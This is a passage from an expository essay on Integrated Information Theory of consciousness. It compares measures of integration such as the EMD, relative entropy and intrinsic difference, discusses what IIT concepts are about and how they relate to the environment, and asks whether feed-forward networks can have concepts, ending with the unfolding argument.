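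The third requirement is that the next state depend only on the present one, because a TPM records only that dependence. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a quantity that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, where the analyst records only whether it is above some threshold. Its chance of staying above the threshold depends on how far above it is, which isn't recorded. There is also no uniform distribution over the possible distances above the threshold, so the TPM has no definite entry.

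If a system has finite memory, one can include the relevant past in the definition of its present state. In IIT, however, the stored past values would presumably become extra elements and change the list of candidate mechanisms. Barrett and Mediano also consider extending the history indefinitely, but the result doesn't converge for some systems, including their random walk.

Memory is a more serious problem for Φ than for a single φ. IIT takes the maximum of Φ over all "grains", meaning all ways of dividing a system into elements, states and time steps, so a single grain with memory leaves that maximum undefined. Finding a mechanism's φ at a given grain requires only that grain's TPM. The gates of ABC are memoryless and have two states each, so only the objection about distances affects their concepts.

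### The same pair with a different distance

The main alternative to the EMD is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which IIT 2.0 used:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log₂( p(s) / q(s) )

Here p is the intact repertoire and q is the repertoire after a cut. For BC over AB, p is 2/3 for the past state 00 and 1/3 for 11. The seven cuts fall into three groups.

| What remains after the cut | Number of cuts | EMD | Relative entropy |
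|---|---|---|---|
| C's evidence that A and B were in the same state | 1 | 1/3 | 0.08 bits |
| B's evidence that A was probably off | 3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| No constraint | 3 | 1/2 | 1.08 bits |

Detaching gate B from the mechanism is the cut that makes the least difference under both measures. Under the EMD, that difference is two thirds as large as for any other cut, but under the relative entropy it is about a twelfth of the next smallest, which makes BC nearly reducible over AB by that measure.

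The larger purview ABC is more irreducible when measured by relative entropy. BC's repertoire over ABC gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the past states 000, 001 and 110. Detaching the past state of C halves the probability of 110 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the relative entropy is 1/3 × log₂ 2, or about 0.33 bits. No other cut gives a smaller value. ABC is therefore the core cause of BC under the relative entropy, whereas AB is the core cause under the EMD.

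The choice of measure doesn't change which mechanisms have concepts, however. Both measures are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so they agree on which cuts make no difference. As long as the repertoires and the permitted cuts don't change, the pair AC has no concept under any such measure, and the other six mechanisms of ABC keep theirs. The choice does affect how irreducible a concept is and which elements it concerns. It can also affect which set of elements is a complex, and so whether a concept belongs to an experience.

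### Hundreds of possible measures

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) catalogues the options for measuring integration. It considers five ways to approximate a system by two independent parts, 12 combinations of which distributions to compare and what to treat as known, and seven ways to measure the difference, which makes 420 measures. Tegmark reports that only a handful have a minimum set of desirable properties, and that some of those are identical.

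He lists five desirable properties for a measure of the difference between two distributions. It should be zero only when the distributions are identical, grow as they become less alike, have an intuitive interpretation, be easy to compute, and be symmetric. The relative entropy has all of these except symmetry, and the EMD has all except ease of computation. The choice between them depends partly on what the measure is used for.

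Tegmark also questions the uniform distribution. In a brain, it would mean that a typical neuron fires about half the time, which he describes as more extreme than an epileptic seizure. One could instead use how often the system visits each of its states, which is defined for continuous variables too. But these frequencies depend on what someone has recorded, and Barrett and Mediano note that they could change as soon as the recording stops. Using them would also change what a concept is. Starting from 100, ABC visits only two of its eight states, so the other six would no longer count.

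*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six measures that use a system's spontaneous activity. According to Barrett and Mediano, the simulations showed profound differences in the measures' behavior, even on small systems. These measures apply to whole systems and don't produce concepts, but the differences are a reason to take the choice of measure seriously.

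### The intrinsic difference

Tononi's group agrees that IIT needs a unique measure. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020) proposed one, the "intrinsic difference" (ID), in *A measure for intrinsic information*. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) used it in *Mechanism Integrated Information* to define φ for single mechanisms. They acknowledge that earlier versions of IIT had no principled reason to prefer the relative entropy, and argue that the quantity and quality of consciousness can't vary with the measure one happens to choose.

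The intrinsic difference has three properties, which they link to IIT's postulates:

- **Causality.** The difference is zero only if the two distributions are identical.
- **Specificity.** The difference depends on a single state, the one for which it is greatest.
- **Intrinsicality.** If a purview with a certain outcome gains another element with a certain outcome, their differences add up ("expansion"). If a purview gains an element that is completely random before and after the cut, the difference is divided by that element's number of states ("dilution").

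They prove that only one formula has all three properties, apart from a constant factor that sets the unit:

ID(p, q) = max over states s of | p(s) × log₂( p(s) / q(s) ) |

The logarithm, called "informativeness", measures how much the cut changes the probability of a state. The factor p(s), called "selectivity", is the probability of that state before the cut. The result is in "ibits", or intrinsic bits. The relative entropy adds up nearly the same expression over all states, whereas the ID keeps only the largest term.

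The 2020 paper motivates dilution with a thought experiment. Someone in a sealed room must pass on messages that arrive on a screen. With one reliable wire, the screen shows a dot or a dash, and relative entropy and ID are both 1. With eight reliable wires, it shows one of 256 characters, and both are 8. If seven of the eight wires carry only noise, the relative entropy is still 1 bit, because an engineer could use an error-correcting code to recover the signal. The person in the room has no access to the wires and sees the right character only one time in 128, so the ID is 1/128 × log₂ 2, or less than 0.01 ibits.

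Applied to BC with the same repertoires, the ID restores the core cause that the relative entropy had changed.

| Measure | Cause φ over AB | Cause φ over ABC | Core cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 1/3 | 1/6 | AB |
| Relative entropy | 0.08 bits | 0.33 bits | ABC |
| ID | 0.28 ibits | 0.14 ibits | AB |

For both purviews, the least damaging cut under the ID detaches gate B. Over AB, this lowers the probability of 00 from 2/3 to 1/2, and over ABC it lowers the probability of each possible state from 1/3 to 1/4. The ratio is 4/3 in both cases, so informativeness is the same. But the most probable state over AB is twice as probable as any state over ABC, so φ is twice as high over AB.

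### Does the uniqueness theorem settle the choice?

The theorem shows which measure follows from the three properties, but not that these are the right properties. Changing one of them can change the core cause. Without dilution, for example, one could use the largest value of log₂(p/q) and ignore selectivity. This measure has the other properties in their 2020 form, but it makes the purviews AB and ABC tie as the cause of BC, each with a φ of about 0.42. Without expansion, one could use the largest change in the probability of any state, which makes them tie at 1/6.

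Barbosa and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the dilution factor is arbitrary. They reply that if information concerns one state, adding a random element with n states must divide the causal power over that state by n. They are assuming that causal power is proportional to the state's probability. The random element divides the probability by n both before and after the cut, so the ratio of the two probabilities doesn't change, and a measure of causal power based on that ratio alone would show no dilution.

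The sealed room doesn't settle this either, because the person inside can't ignore the noisy wires, while IIT's search can leave noisy elements out of a purview. When gate A is on, its effect φ over the next state of B is 0.5 ibits. Adding the next state of C, which A alone doesn't influence, lowers φ to 0.25 ibits, so the search selects B. Dilution is useful here because it stops purviews from filling up with irrelevant elements, but this reason comes from how the theory works rather than from experience.

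The specificity property has changed once. The 2020 version had no absolute value, so only increases in probability could count. The 2021 version added an absolute value because a mechanism can also have an effect by making a state less likely. In one of the 2021 examples, a mechanism's selected effect is that three elements will all be off, even though the mechanism makes this state less probable than it would be after the cut. Each paper proves uniqueness for its own version. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues again describe informativeness as an increase in probability.

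The choice of measure therefore depends on the theorem's premises. This is still progress, because an explicit premise is easier to debate than a distance adopted for convenience. But the theorem covers only how to compare two distributions, not which cuts to allow or whether to take the smaller of the cause and effect values. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, argue that even a well-defined procedure would need a proof that it is the only one consistent with the axioms. Researchers still use several measures, and *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) compares four, including those of IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0.

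### From concepts to distinctions

IIT 4.0 replaces the EMD with the ID and also changes what a concept contains. A concept in IIT 3.0 contains two probability distributions, whereas its counterpart in IIT 4.0, a distinction, contains one cause state and one effect state. The effect of gate A used to be that B would come on with probability 1/2, up from 1/4, and is now the state "B on".

Gate A's cause changes more. In IIT 3.0, it was that at least one of B and C was on. Under the ID, A's cause φ is 0.28 ibits over B or C alone but only 0.14 over BC, because BC's probability is spread over three states. So the cause is either "B on" or "C on", which still tie. "At least one was on" is no longer a possible cause, though it is arguably the best description of what an active OR gate implies about its inputs.

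The permitted cuts have changed too. In IIT 3.0, a cut can detach a single purview element while the mechanism stays whole. Barbosa and colleagues (2021) argue that such a cut doesn't take the mechanism apart. Their "disintegrating partitions" must either split the mechanism or cut all of it off from the entire purview. These partitions can also have more than two parts, which matters when two inputs to the same element cancel each other out.

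A single-element mechanism now has only one possible cut, which separates it from its whole purview. Under the old rule, its φ could not exceed what it specified about its least constrained purview element. The new rule also makes dilution more important, because with only this one cut, adding an element to the effect purview could never lower φ under the EMD or the relative entropy. Nothing would then favour small purviews.

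IIT 4.0 also adds relations. Two or more distinctions are related if their causes or effects overlap on the same elements in the same state. In ABC, the gates B and C and the pair BC all have effects in which A is off, so a relation binds them. Each relation has its own φ, written φᵣ, and each distinction has a φ written φ_d. The Φ of a complex is now the sum of all these values:

Φ = Σ φ_d + Σ φᵣ

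The order of the analysis is also reversed. One first identifies the complex and then calculates the distinctions, instead of starting from a set's concepts. To identify the complex, one uses a separate quantity, the system integrated information φₛ, which measures how irreducibly the set as a whole specifies its own cause and effect states.

These whole-system states also restrict which distinctions count. Albantakis and colleagues include only those that agree with the cause and effect states of the complex, since an experience must be one specific experience. If ABC is a complex, this rule would remove gate A from its structure. When C is treated as random, A makes B more likely to come on. But C is actually off, so the next state of the whole is certain to be 001, with B off. A's effect contradicts this, so A contributes no distinction, even though its φ is above zero.

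### Which objections remain?

The ID compares the probabilities of the same state before and after a cut, so it needs no distance between states. This answers one part of the objection about distances. The other part, how to compare distributions, now depends on whether one accepts the three properties. IIT 4.0 also drops Oizumi and colleagues' idea that φ should depend on whether two states differ in one element or two. Barbosa and colleagues (2021) say that the EMD was partly an attempt to capture how distinctions overlap, and relations now capture this explicitly.

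The other two objections remain. Albantakis and colleagues assume a finite number of states and discrete time steps, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues conclude that the theory still gives no result for brains, whose activity has memory at the grains that researchers typically use to model it. They also consider Kleiner and Tull's suggestion to calculate with whole future trajectories instead of only the next state. They think it doesn't solve the problem, because one must still predict how one part of the system will develop without knowing the state of another, and if there is memory, a distribution over the other part's present states isn't enough.

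Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, notes a possible defence from some recent formulations of IIT, which distinguish fundamental causal events, which are memoryless, from their physical manifestations, which may not be. Kearney doubts that this will persuade sceptics. A practical difficulty would also remain, because finding the concepts of neurons or brain areas requires a TPM at their own grain.

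Kearney's own proposal keeps the concepts and core causes of IIT 3.0 but bases them on the principle of maximum caliber. Given some constraints, this principle selects the probability distribution over whole sequences of states that requires the fewest further assumptions. Information is how far a system's actual behaviour deviates from this distribution. Kearney derives IIT 3.0's cause and effect repertoires from the principle and presents it as a way to extend the theory to other kinds of dynamics. This gives the uniform distributions a rationale, since they result from assuming as little as possible. It is less clear why a system's experience should depend on what an analyst would assume about it.

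The theory's proponents have also revised the measure again. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has alternatives. They therefore add a quantity called "intrinsic differentiation", which for effects is

−log₂( probability of the system's effect state, given its current state )

The new φₛ can't exceed the differentiation on either the cause or the effect side. The effect-side differentiation is zero if the effect state is certain, so a deterministic system always has a φₛ of zero. In the simplest example, a single on-off unit keeps its present state with some fixed probability. Its φₛ is zero if that probability is 1/2 or 1, and reaches its maximum of about 0.43 ibits at 0.744.

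A deterministic system can therefore fail even if every cut would change it a lot, as *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out. One such system is ABC, the circuit that Oizumi and colleagues used to explain what a complex is. State 100 always leads to 001, so its effect differentiation and its φₛ are zero, and ABC would no longer be a complex.

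Mayner, Marshall and Tononi still use the ID, and the uniqueness theorem still holds, but they changed how many times the theory applies the ID and how it combines the results, which the theorem doesn't cover. So far, they have revised only the measure for whole systems. But Albantakis and colleagues require distinctions to meet the same postulates as systems, apart from composition, so one could ask why a single mechanism doesn't need alternatives too. If it did, the current core effect of BC, that A will certainly be off, would have a φ of zero.

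## What is a concept about?

According to IIT, a concept is about the elements in the purviews of its core cause and core effect. In the circuit ABC, the concept of gate A is about the states of B and C one time step earlier and the state of B one time step later. Since a purview can't include anything outside the candidate set, the concepts of a complex are never directly about the outside world.

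This is an odd result for a theory of experience, since most experiences seem to be about things in the world. Oizumi and colleagues accept it and hold that the meaning of an experience comes from how its concepts relate to one another.

### A segment detector

Their main example is a network of ten elements called the "segment/dot system". Its letters are unrelated to those in the ABC example. Elements A, B and C receive signals from the left, middle and right pixels of a three-pixel image, along with feedback from inside the network. F and J are XOR gates that also send signals out of the network. The other eight elements add up excitatory and inhibitory inputs and turn on when the total exceeds a threshold. In the state under study, the left and middle pixels have been on for some time and the right pixel is off.

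IIT describes each element of this network by what its state implies about the rest of the network, whereas a neuroscientist recording from the network would describe each element by the images that turn it on.

| Element | An observer's description | Its concept |
|---|---|---|
| A | Responds to the left pixel | Constrains elements higher up in the network |
| D | Detects two adjacent pixels on the left | Constrains the past of A, B and J, among others, and the future of A |
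| F | Detects a segment on either side | Implies that D or its right-hand counterpart E was on |

The two descriptions nearly agree for D. If D is on, A and B were both on, which happens when the two left pixels are on. The descriptions differ for A. The left pixel helps to turn A on, but it lies outside the complex, so A's concept can only be about the elements that exchange signals with A.

Oizumi and colleagues suggest that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, might work like A. When each eye sees a different image, a viewer is usually conscious of only one at a time, yet some neurons in this area respond to bars in the image the viewer doesn't see. Such findings seem to support Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that the area contributes nothing directly to consciousness. But if its neurons have concepts about one another and about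 higher areas, they could contribute something both images share, such as spatial continuity, while higher areas contribute the bars. Oizumi and colleagues admit that this may be far-fetched.

F alone doesn't specify "segment". Its state implies that D or E was on, but not what D and E respond to. D's concept adds that A and B were on, and other concepts add further constraints. According to Oizumi and colleagues, the meaning "segment" exists only in how these concepts interlock, so the meaning of each concept depends on the whole conceptual structure. They call meaning "self-referential" and "holistic", and leave the details of how concepts interlock to later work.

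In IIT 4.0, relations link distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, use the pattern of overlaps to explain why some experiences feel as they do. In a grid with connections in both directions, a group of neighbouring units can have its cause and its effect over those same units. They argue that many such distinctions, overlapping and including one another, give the experience of space its fixed "here" and "there". In a grid whose connections run one way, cause and effect fall on different units, and Grasso and colleagues link this to the feeling of time flowing.

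This implies that if damage to the visual cortex causes a blind spot, the space around it should look warped, because the surrounding regions now relate to one another differently. Researchers are testing this prediction in a collaboration between proponents of rival theories. A positive result would support the claim that connectivity shapes spatial experience, though it wouldn't show that spatial experience is a structure of distinctions.

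### Light and temperature

Oizumi and colleagues use a "photodiode" of two elements, a detector D and a predictor P, to illustrate how little a small structure can mean. P copies D. D has three inputs, two from a light source and one from P, and turns on if at least two of them are on. When exactly one light input is on, D also copies P. The pair then works like gates A and C of the circuit ABC with B fixed at off, and has the same Φ of 1 and two concepts, each with a φ of 1/2. If both elements are on, D's state implies that P was on and will be on, and P's state implies the same about D.

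These concepts have nothing to do with light. A temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same two concepts and, according to IIT, the same experience. The structure also has the same shape in all four states of the pair, so the experience wouldn't depend on whether the detector was on. Oizumi and colleagues describe the experience roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". They think only a set of concepts comparable to a human brain's could specify the experience of light.

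Light does affect whether the photodiode has concepts, because the analyst holds the external inputs fixed as background conditions. Whatever P does, D is on if both light inputs are fixed on and off if both are fixed off. P then has no effect on D, so neither element has a concept. On this account, the photodiode is conscious in intermediate light but not in bright light or darkness.

### Categories, chairs and apples

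Philosophers and psychologists usually expect more of an ordinary concept. The concept of a chair refers to chairs, lets people tell chairs from other things, and supports inferences such as "I can sit on this". Different people can also share it.

F partly meets the requirement for categorisation. It responds to segments on the left and the right, and its cause repertoire covers the past states of D and E that could have turned it on, somewhat as a category covers its members. But these past states are states of the network, not images or objects.

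Oizumi and colleagues compared core causes with ordinary concepts such as "chair" and "apple", which leave out accidental details. The comparison would support the rule of one cause per mechanism if choosing a single core cause explained how concepts become general.

The segment/dot system suggests that a concept's generality doesn't come from the search over purviews. F's concept ignores whether the segment is on the left or the right, but its core cause must include both D and E, because F is an XOR gate. F is general because its cause repertoire allows either of two past states, which follows from the type of gate and would be true without any search.

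Choosing a single core cause can also exclude an input that isn't accidental. When one input to the OR gate in ABC was 1% less reliable than the other, the less reliable input dropped out of the core cause even though it mattered almost as much. The remark about chairs and apples is therefore an analogy between two different ways of leaving things out. Evidence would require finding the core causes of neurons that respond to chairs in general and showing that they exclude the inputs that vary from chair to chair.

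Grasso and colleagues now explain generality differently. They describe the experience of an object as the binding of a "configuration", such as a particular handwritten s, to a "concept", the letter S in general. IIT 4.0 had dropped the word "concept", and they bring it back in something close to its everyday sense. Units that respond to a combination of features would specify configurations, units that respond to any of several configurations would specify concepts, and relations would bind the two. They predict that damage to high-level visual areas can impair the experience of an object as such without impairing the experience of its features, and they say that clinical cases already suggest this.

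This account is described as still under development. One difficulty is that a distinction in IIT 4.0 has a single cause state. If F reads only D and E and is on, the past states "D on, E off" and "D off, E on" tie with a φ of 0.5 ibits, and F's distinction can contain only one of them. The other state, which makes F general, would have to come from elsewhere in the structure.

### From causal roles to inferences

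Oizumi and colleagues give the feedback in the segment/dot system a predictive function. After a strong segment, the network becomes more sensitive to similar images, so a weaker segment can still turn on the detector. An observer might call this increased sensitivity an expectation. It depends on the same connections that give the elements their concepts.

However, a core effect isn't a conclusion about what will happen. In state 100 of ABC, gate A's core effect is that B becomes more likely to turn on, even though B is certain to stay off. Someone who reasoned from the states of both A and C would discard the prediction based on A alone.

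IIT partly resembles conceptual role theories in philosophy, which define a concept by its role among other concepts, but in those theories the role is usually one in reasoning or behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* notes that IIT's starting points rule out functionalism, which explains experience by how a system operates. An IIT concept can therefore accompany an inference, but its use in inference doesn't define it.

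### The same percept without a segment

Reference is harder for IIT to explain. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) examines it in two simulated 13-unit networks, B1 and B2, using the measures of IIT 4.0. In each network, eight units relay an eight-pixel image, four detect patterns in groups of five neighbouring pixels, and one, M, responds if any detector is on. The detectors in B1 respond to a "segment" of two or three adjacent lit pixels with unlit pixels around it. Those in B2 respond to a "centered odd" pattern, in which either the middle pixel or the middle three are lit.

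Three adjacent lit pixels fit both the description "segment" and the description "centered odd", so they turn on the same units in networks B1 and B2. The networks' structures still differ, because their detectors would have responded differently to other images. According to Mayner and colleagues, the image therefore means "segment" for B1 and "centered odd" for B2.

Mayner and colleagues then considered the three-pixel pattern in three environments for B1. In the first, a process produces groups of three lit pixels. In the second, processes produce only pairs, but two pairs sometimes overlap to make three. The third is random noise. B1 can respond with the same state and the same structure in all three, so according to IIT its experience would be the same. They conclude that the percept refers to something in the environment only in the first case.

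This makes error hard to explain. Someone who mistakes a coat stand for a person in a dark room is wrong about the coat stand, but a structure that is only about its own elements can't be wrong about anything outside them. A proponent could reply that error lies in the relation between an experience and its environment. B1 would then be in error when it has a three-pixel percept and no process in its environment produces groups of three.

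That reply assumes that the percept should refer to a process that produces groups of three. If it refers to three adjacent lit pixels, B1 is right in all three environments, since three adjacent pixels are lit in each. The structure is the same either way, so it can't determine which of these the percept refers to, or whether the percept is an error.

Mayner and colleagues prefer to describe the link between experience and environment as an adaptation, an interpretation that works well enough, rather than a representation in the usual sense. They note that a system able to act on its surroundings could learn to tell overlapping pairs from a real group of three, and could then lose its unneeded detector. This offers a standard for judging interpretations, but the standard comes from the system's history and needs, which IIT leaves out of the meaning of a present experience.

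Some philosophers distinguish narrow content, which depends only on the thinker, from wide content, which also depends on the thinker's surroundings. IIT's concepts could at most provide narrow content. A full account of what someone's thought of a chair refers to would need more.

### Matching with the environment

IIT's proponents describe the fit between a system and its surroundings as "matching". In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues suggested measuring it by comparing the structures that a system has in its usual environment with those it has in a scrambled version of that environment. Mayner and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They first measure how far a stimulus is responsible for a mechanism's state:

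triggering coefficient = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the mechanism's state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state, and 0 by definition if the stimulus doesn't make the state more likely. When an image containing a segment turned on M in B1, the coefficient was 0.83, which corresponds to a rise in M's probability of being on from about 0.44 to 0.87.

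Multiplying a distinction's φ by its triggering coefficient gives the amount of it that the stimulus triggered. A relation's coefficient is the average over the distinctions it binds. For a sequence of stimuli, one adds up these amounts but counts each distinction or relation only once, at its highest value. The total, called "perceptual differentiation", is high if the stimuli trigger structures that are both rich and different from one another. Matching is then

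matching = perceptual differentiation from the environment − perceptual differentiation from noise

with the difference averaged over many sequences. One uses the stretch of the sequence where this average is largest, because a long enough run of noise contains every possible stimulus and would trigger everything that the environment does.

Mayner and colleagues simulated 32 sequences of four stimuli for each combination of network and environment. B1 had higher matching in an environment rich in segments, and B2 in one rich in centered odd patterns. They had built the networks to detect these patterns, so the result mainly confirms that the measure works as intended. They also assumed that the networks were parts of complexes, and they calculated only a sample of the distinctions and relations because a full calculation was infeasible even for 13 units.

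For real brains, the variety of neural activity serves as a substitute for the diversity of structures. In earlier brain scans by Tononi's group, activity in the cortex was more varied during a film than during television noise, and more varied when the film ran in order than when it was scrambled. This fits the idea that meaningful stimuli trigger more diverse structures. But a theory on which the brain represents its surroundings could predict the same result, so the result isn't evidence that meaning is intrinsic.

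Matching doesn't solve the problem of reference either, because it gives one number for a whole system and environment and doesn't pair any particular distinction with an object. Mayner and colleagues expect well-adapted brains to reflect features of the environment that matter for survival, but they also allow for percepts with no straightforward counterpart there, such as beauty.

### Can two systems share a concept?

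Two copies of ABC in the same state have concepts of exactly the same shape, so systems can in principle share concepts. The photodiode and the temperature sensor also share all of their concepts, although one responds to light and the other to heat, so sharing is too easy for systems this small. Holism could make sharing impossible for large systems, because no two brains have exactly the same structure. If the meaning of a concept depends on the whole structure, a difference anywhere could change the meaning of every concept.

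The problem arises even within one system. When the segment moves from the left to the right in the segment/dot system, the concept of the pair DI disappears and that of the pair EG appears. F is on in both cases, and its state still implies that D or E was on. But if the whole structure determines what F's concept means, "segment" means something slightly different on each side, even though a general concept was supposed to mean the same in both places.

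Relations make this dependence measurable in IIT 4.0. Mayner and colleagues assign each distinction its own φ plus a share of the φ of every relation it belongs to. For one active detector in B1, relations contributed 8.79 of the total of 8.88, so about 99% of the detector's contribution to the structure depended on other distinctions.

Two people can arguably share a meaning if their structures are similar. In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) contrast meaning as a structure with meaning as a message or code. If meaning is a structure, communication doesn't transfer it from one person to another. Mayner and colleagues say that communication triggers similar structures in both people, and they expect brains that have adapted to the same environment to have similar percepts.

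This makes sharing a matter of degree, which may be enough for everyday communication. But "similar enough to share a concept" has no precise meaning in IIT until someone defines a measure of similarity between different systems. IIT 3.0's distance compares structures of the same set of elements before and after a cut, whereas two brains have different elements and different numbers of them. Mayner and colleagues leave to future work even the question of how best to measure the diversity of one system's structures.

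### Does the meaning depend only on the complex?

Proponents of IIT call a concept's meaning intrinsic because it involves only the complex. Philosophers usually define an intrinsic property more strictly, as one that doesn't constitutively depend on anything outside the thing that has it. Height is intrinsic in this sense, but being the tallest person in a room isn't, because a taller person could walk in.

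*Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch, 2019) develops an objection that the philosopher David Chalmers had raised briefly. Consciousness seems intrinsic, but IIT identifies it with having more Φ than any overlapping system, a property that depends on what else exists. In one of Mørch's examples, someone connects more and more brains into a grid until the grid has more Φ than any of the brains. Connecting the last brain would end the separate consciousness of all the others, including those too far away for the change to affect them causally.

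Mørch's argument concerns consciousness as a whole, but it also applies to what a concept is about. If ABC is left alone in state 100, gate B never comes on. Suppose someone replaces B with an element that can never turn on. All three elements go through the same states as before, and A, C and the connections between them are unchanged. But B no longer responds to anything, so the complex is now AC instead of ABC. Before the swap, A's contribution to experience was that B or C had been on and that B had become more likely to come on. After it, A's contribution is that C was on and will be on.

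A proponent of the theory could reject the intuition that consciousness is intrinsic in the philosophers' sense. They could also drop the requirement of maximal Φ, so that ABC and AC both have experiences and A contributes something different to each. Mørch points out that this would fill the world with overlapping minds and wouldn't fully remove the problem, because Φ itself is extrinsic in another sense.

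According to Mørch, nearly every theory of consciousness must give up at least one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems don't overlap, and that more fundamental properties constitute consciousness. Mørch suggests that IIT's best option may be to give up the third. An experience would then no longer consist of a structure of causes and effects, so a concept's core cause and core effect could at most correspond to part of its meaning.

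## Which network architectures have concepts?

In IIT 3.0, a network has a concept if some unit or group of units has both an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the network. Many networks meet this condition, including some without feedback. However, a concept contributes to an experience only if it belongs to a complex, which must contain feedback loops. The units are physical elements, such as neurons or logic gates, with physical connections between them. Networks simulated on a computer are a separate question.

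### A chain of three COPY gates

Suppose three COPY gates, A, B and C, form a chain. (They are unrelated to the OR, AND and XOR gates of the circuit ABC.) A copies a signal from outside, B copies A, C copies B, and all three are on.

If B is on, A must have been on one time step earlier. Cutting the connection from A to B would lower the probability of this from 1 to 1/2, so B has a cause φ of 1/2. B being on also ensures that C will be on next, and cutting the connection from B to C would lower that probability from 1 to 1/2 as well. B therefore has a concept with a φ of 1/2, three times the φ of the OR gate in the circuit ABC.

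No other mechanism in the chain has a concept. A has no cause within the set, because its input comes from outside, and C has no effect within it. Any group that includes A or C is reducible, because detaching A from the group's cause, or C from its effect, changes nothing.

The chain is not a complex. No connection runs from C back to A or B, so a one-way cut from C to the other two severs nothing, and Φ is 0.

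Replacing the outside signal to A with a connection from C turns the chain into a ring. Each gate now has a concept with a φ of 1/2. Every one-way cut severs one connection, which removes one gate's effect and the next gate's cause. Two of the three concepts disappear, so Φ is 1 and the ring is a complex. B has the same core cause, core effect and φ as in the chain, but according to IIT it now contributes to an experience.

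The loop doesn't have to be active. Oizumi and colleagues analysed a network of four COPY gates that were all off and found that it was a complex, because each gate would still respond if its input turned on. They contrast this with theories that require actual feedback signals.

### Hidden units

In a layered feed-forward network, signals pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer and never return. If the candidate set is the whole network, each hidden unit can have a concept, as B can, because it has inputs in the previous layer and targets in the next. Units in the input and output layers can't, for the same reasons as A and C.

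Groups of hidden units can have concepts too, if they share inputs and targets. For example, the even-number gate and the majority gate described earlier had a joint concept without any feedback. In a strictly layered network, such groups lie within a single layer, because units in different layers share neither inputs nor targets.

Whether a feed-forward network "has concepts" therefore depends on which condition one means. Its hidden units can specify irreducible causes and effects within the network, but not as part of a complex. IIT 4.0 is less ambiguous because it identifies the complex before calculating distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a purely feed-forward system can't support a cause-effect structure.

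### Why feed-forward networks have no Φ

Oizumi and colleagues argue that a feed-forward network contains no complex. The input layer has no causes within the network and the output layer has no effects within it, so neither can belong to a complex. Once these layers are removed, the next ones become the input and output layers, and the same reasoning applies. Eventually only two layers are left, with connections in one direction, and these can't form a complex either.

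A shorter argument starts from the rule that a set of units has a Φ of 0 unless one can get from any unit in it to any other by following the connections. No set of two or more units in a feed-forward network meets this condition, whatever the units compute, and a single unit can't be a complex.

A system needs loops to have a Φ above 0, but loops alone are not enough. In the circuit ABC, gates A and B send signals to each other, but the pair has a Φ of 0 when the circuit is in state 100.

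### Two networks with the same behaviour

A feed-forward network can reproduce what a network with loops does, at least for a limited time. Suppose gate U turns on if exactly one of gate V and an external input was on, and V copies U. U then copies V when the input is off and does the opposite of V when the input is on. Either way, the pair is a complex with a Φ of 1 and two concepts, each with a φ of 1/2.

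If both gates are initially off, U is on whenever an odd number of the inputs from one, three, five and so on steps ago were on. A feed-forward circuit can store these inputs instead of feeding its own output back. Four COPY gates in a row pass the input along, one gate per time step. An output gate reads the external input and the second and fourth COPY gates, and turns on if an odd number of the three were on. Its output matches U's for the first six time steps. At the seventh, U still depends on the first input, which the feed-forward circuit no longer stores. A longer row of COPY gates would extend the match.

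The feed-forward circuit also has two concepts, each with a φ of 1/2, which belong to the second and third COPY gates. The two circuits behave alike for six steps and have the same number of concepts with the same φ values, but the feed-forward circuit has a Φ of 0 and the other has a Φ of 1.

Oizumi and colleagues constructed a larger pair in the same way. Their recurrent network forms a complex in every state, with 17 concepts and a Φ of 0.76 in the state they illustrate. Its feed-forward counterpart gives the same outputs over at least four time steps, for all 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations of inputs, but contains no complex. The feed-forward network needs many more units and connections, and its first layers must run faster to make up for the extra layers.

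We therefore can't tell from a system's behaviour whether it is a complex. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch infer that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, meaning a test based only on a machine's responses.

Even a record of a system's internal states may not be enough to determine which concepts it has. In presenting IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues compare three small systems that behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, yet form different complexes with different distinctions. One of the systems is reducible because one of its units sends signals to the other two units but receives none back.

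### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn the existence of such pairs against IIT. Their target is any "causal structure theory", which makes consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact and not on what function the system performs. Another example is recurrent processing theory, on which seeing becomes conscious when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. The argument has four premises:

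1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in research on consciousness are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, except by measuring brain activity or other internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to explain.

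Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. They are false if the feed-forward copy of a conscious system is also conscious, and outside science if it is not, because no experiment could show that the copy lacks consciousness.

In one thought experiment, surgeons replace the parts of a brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still reports hearing rain and understanding speech. Proponents of a causal structure theory must either accept that the patient still hears consciously or claim that the patient's experience has changed in a way that no report would reveal.

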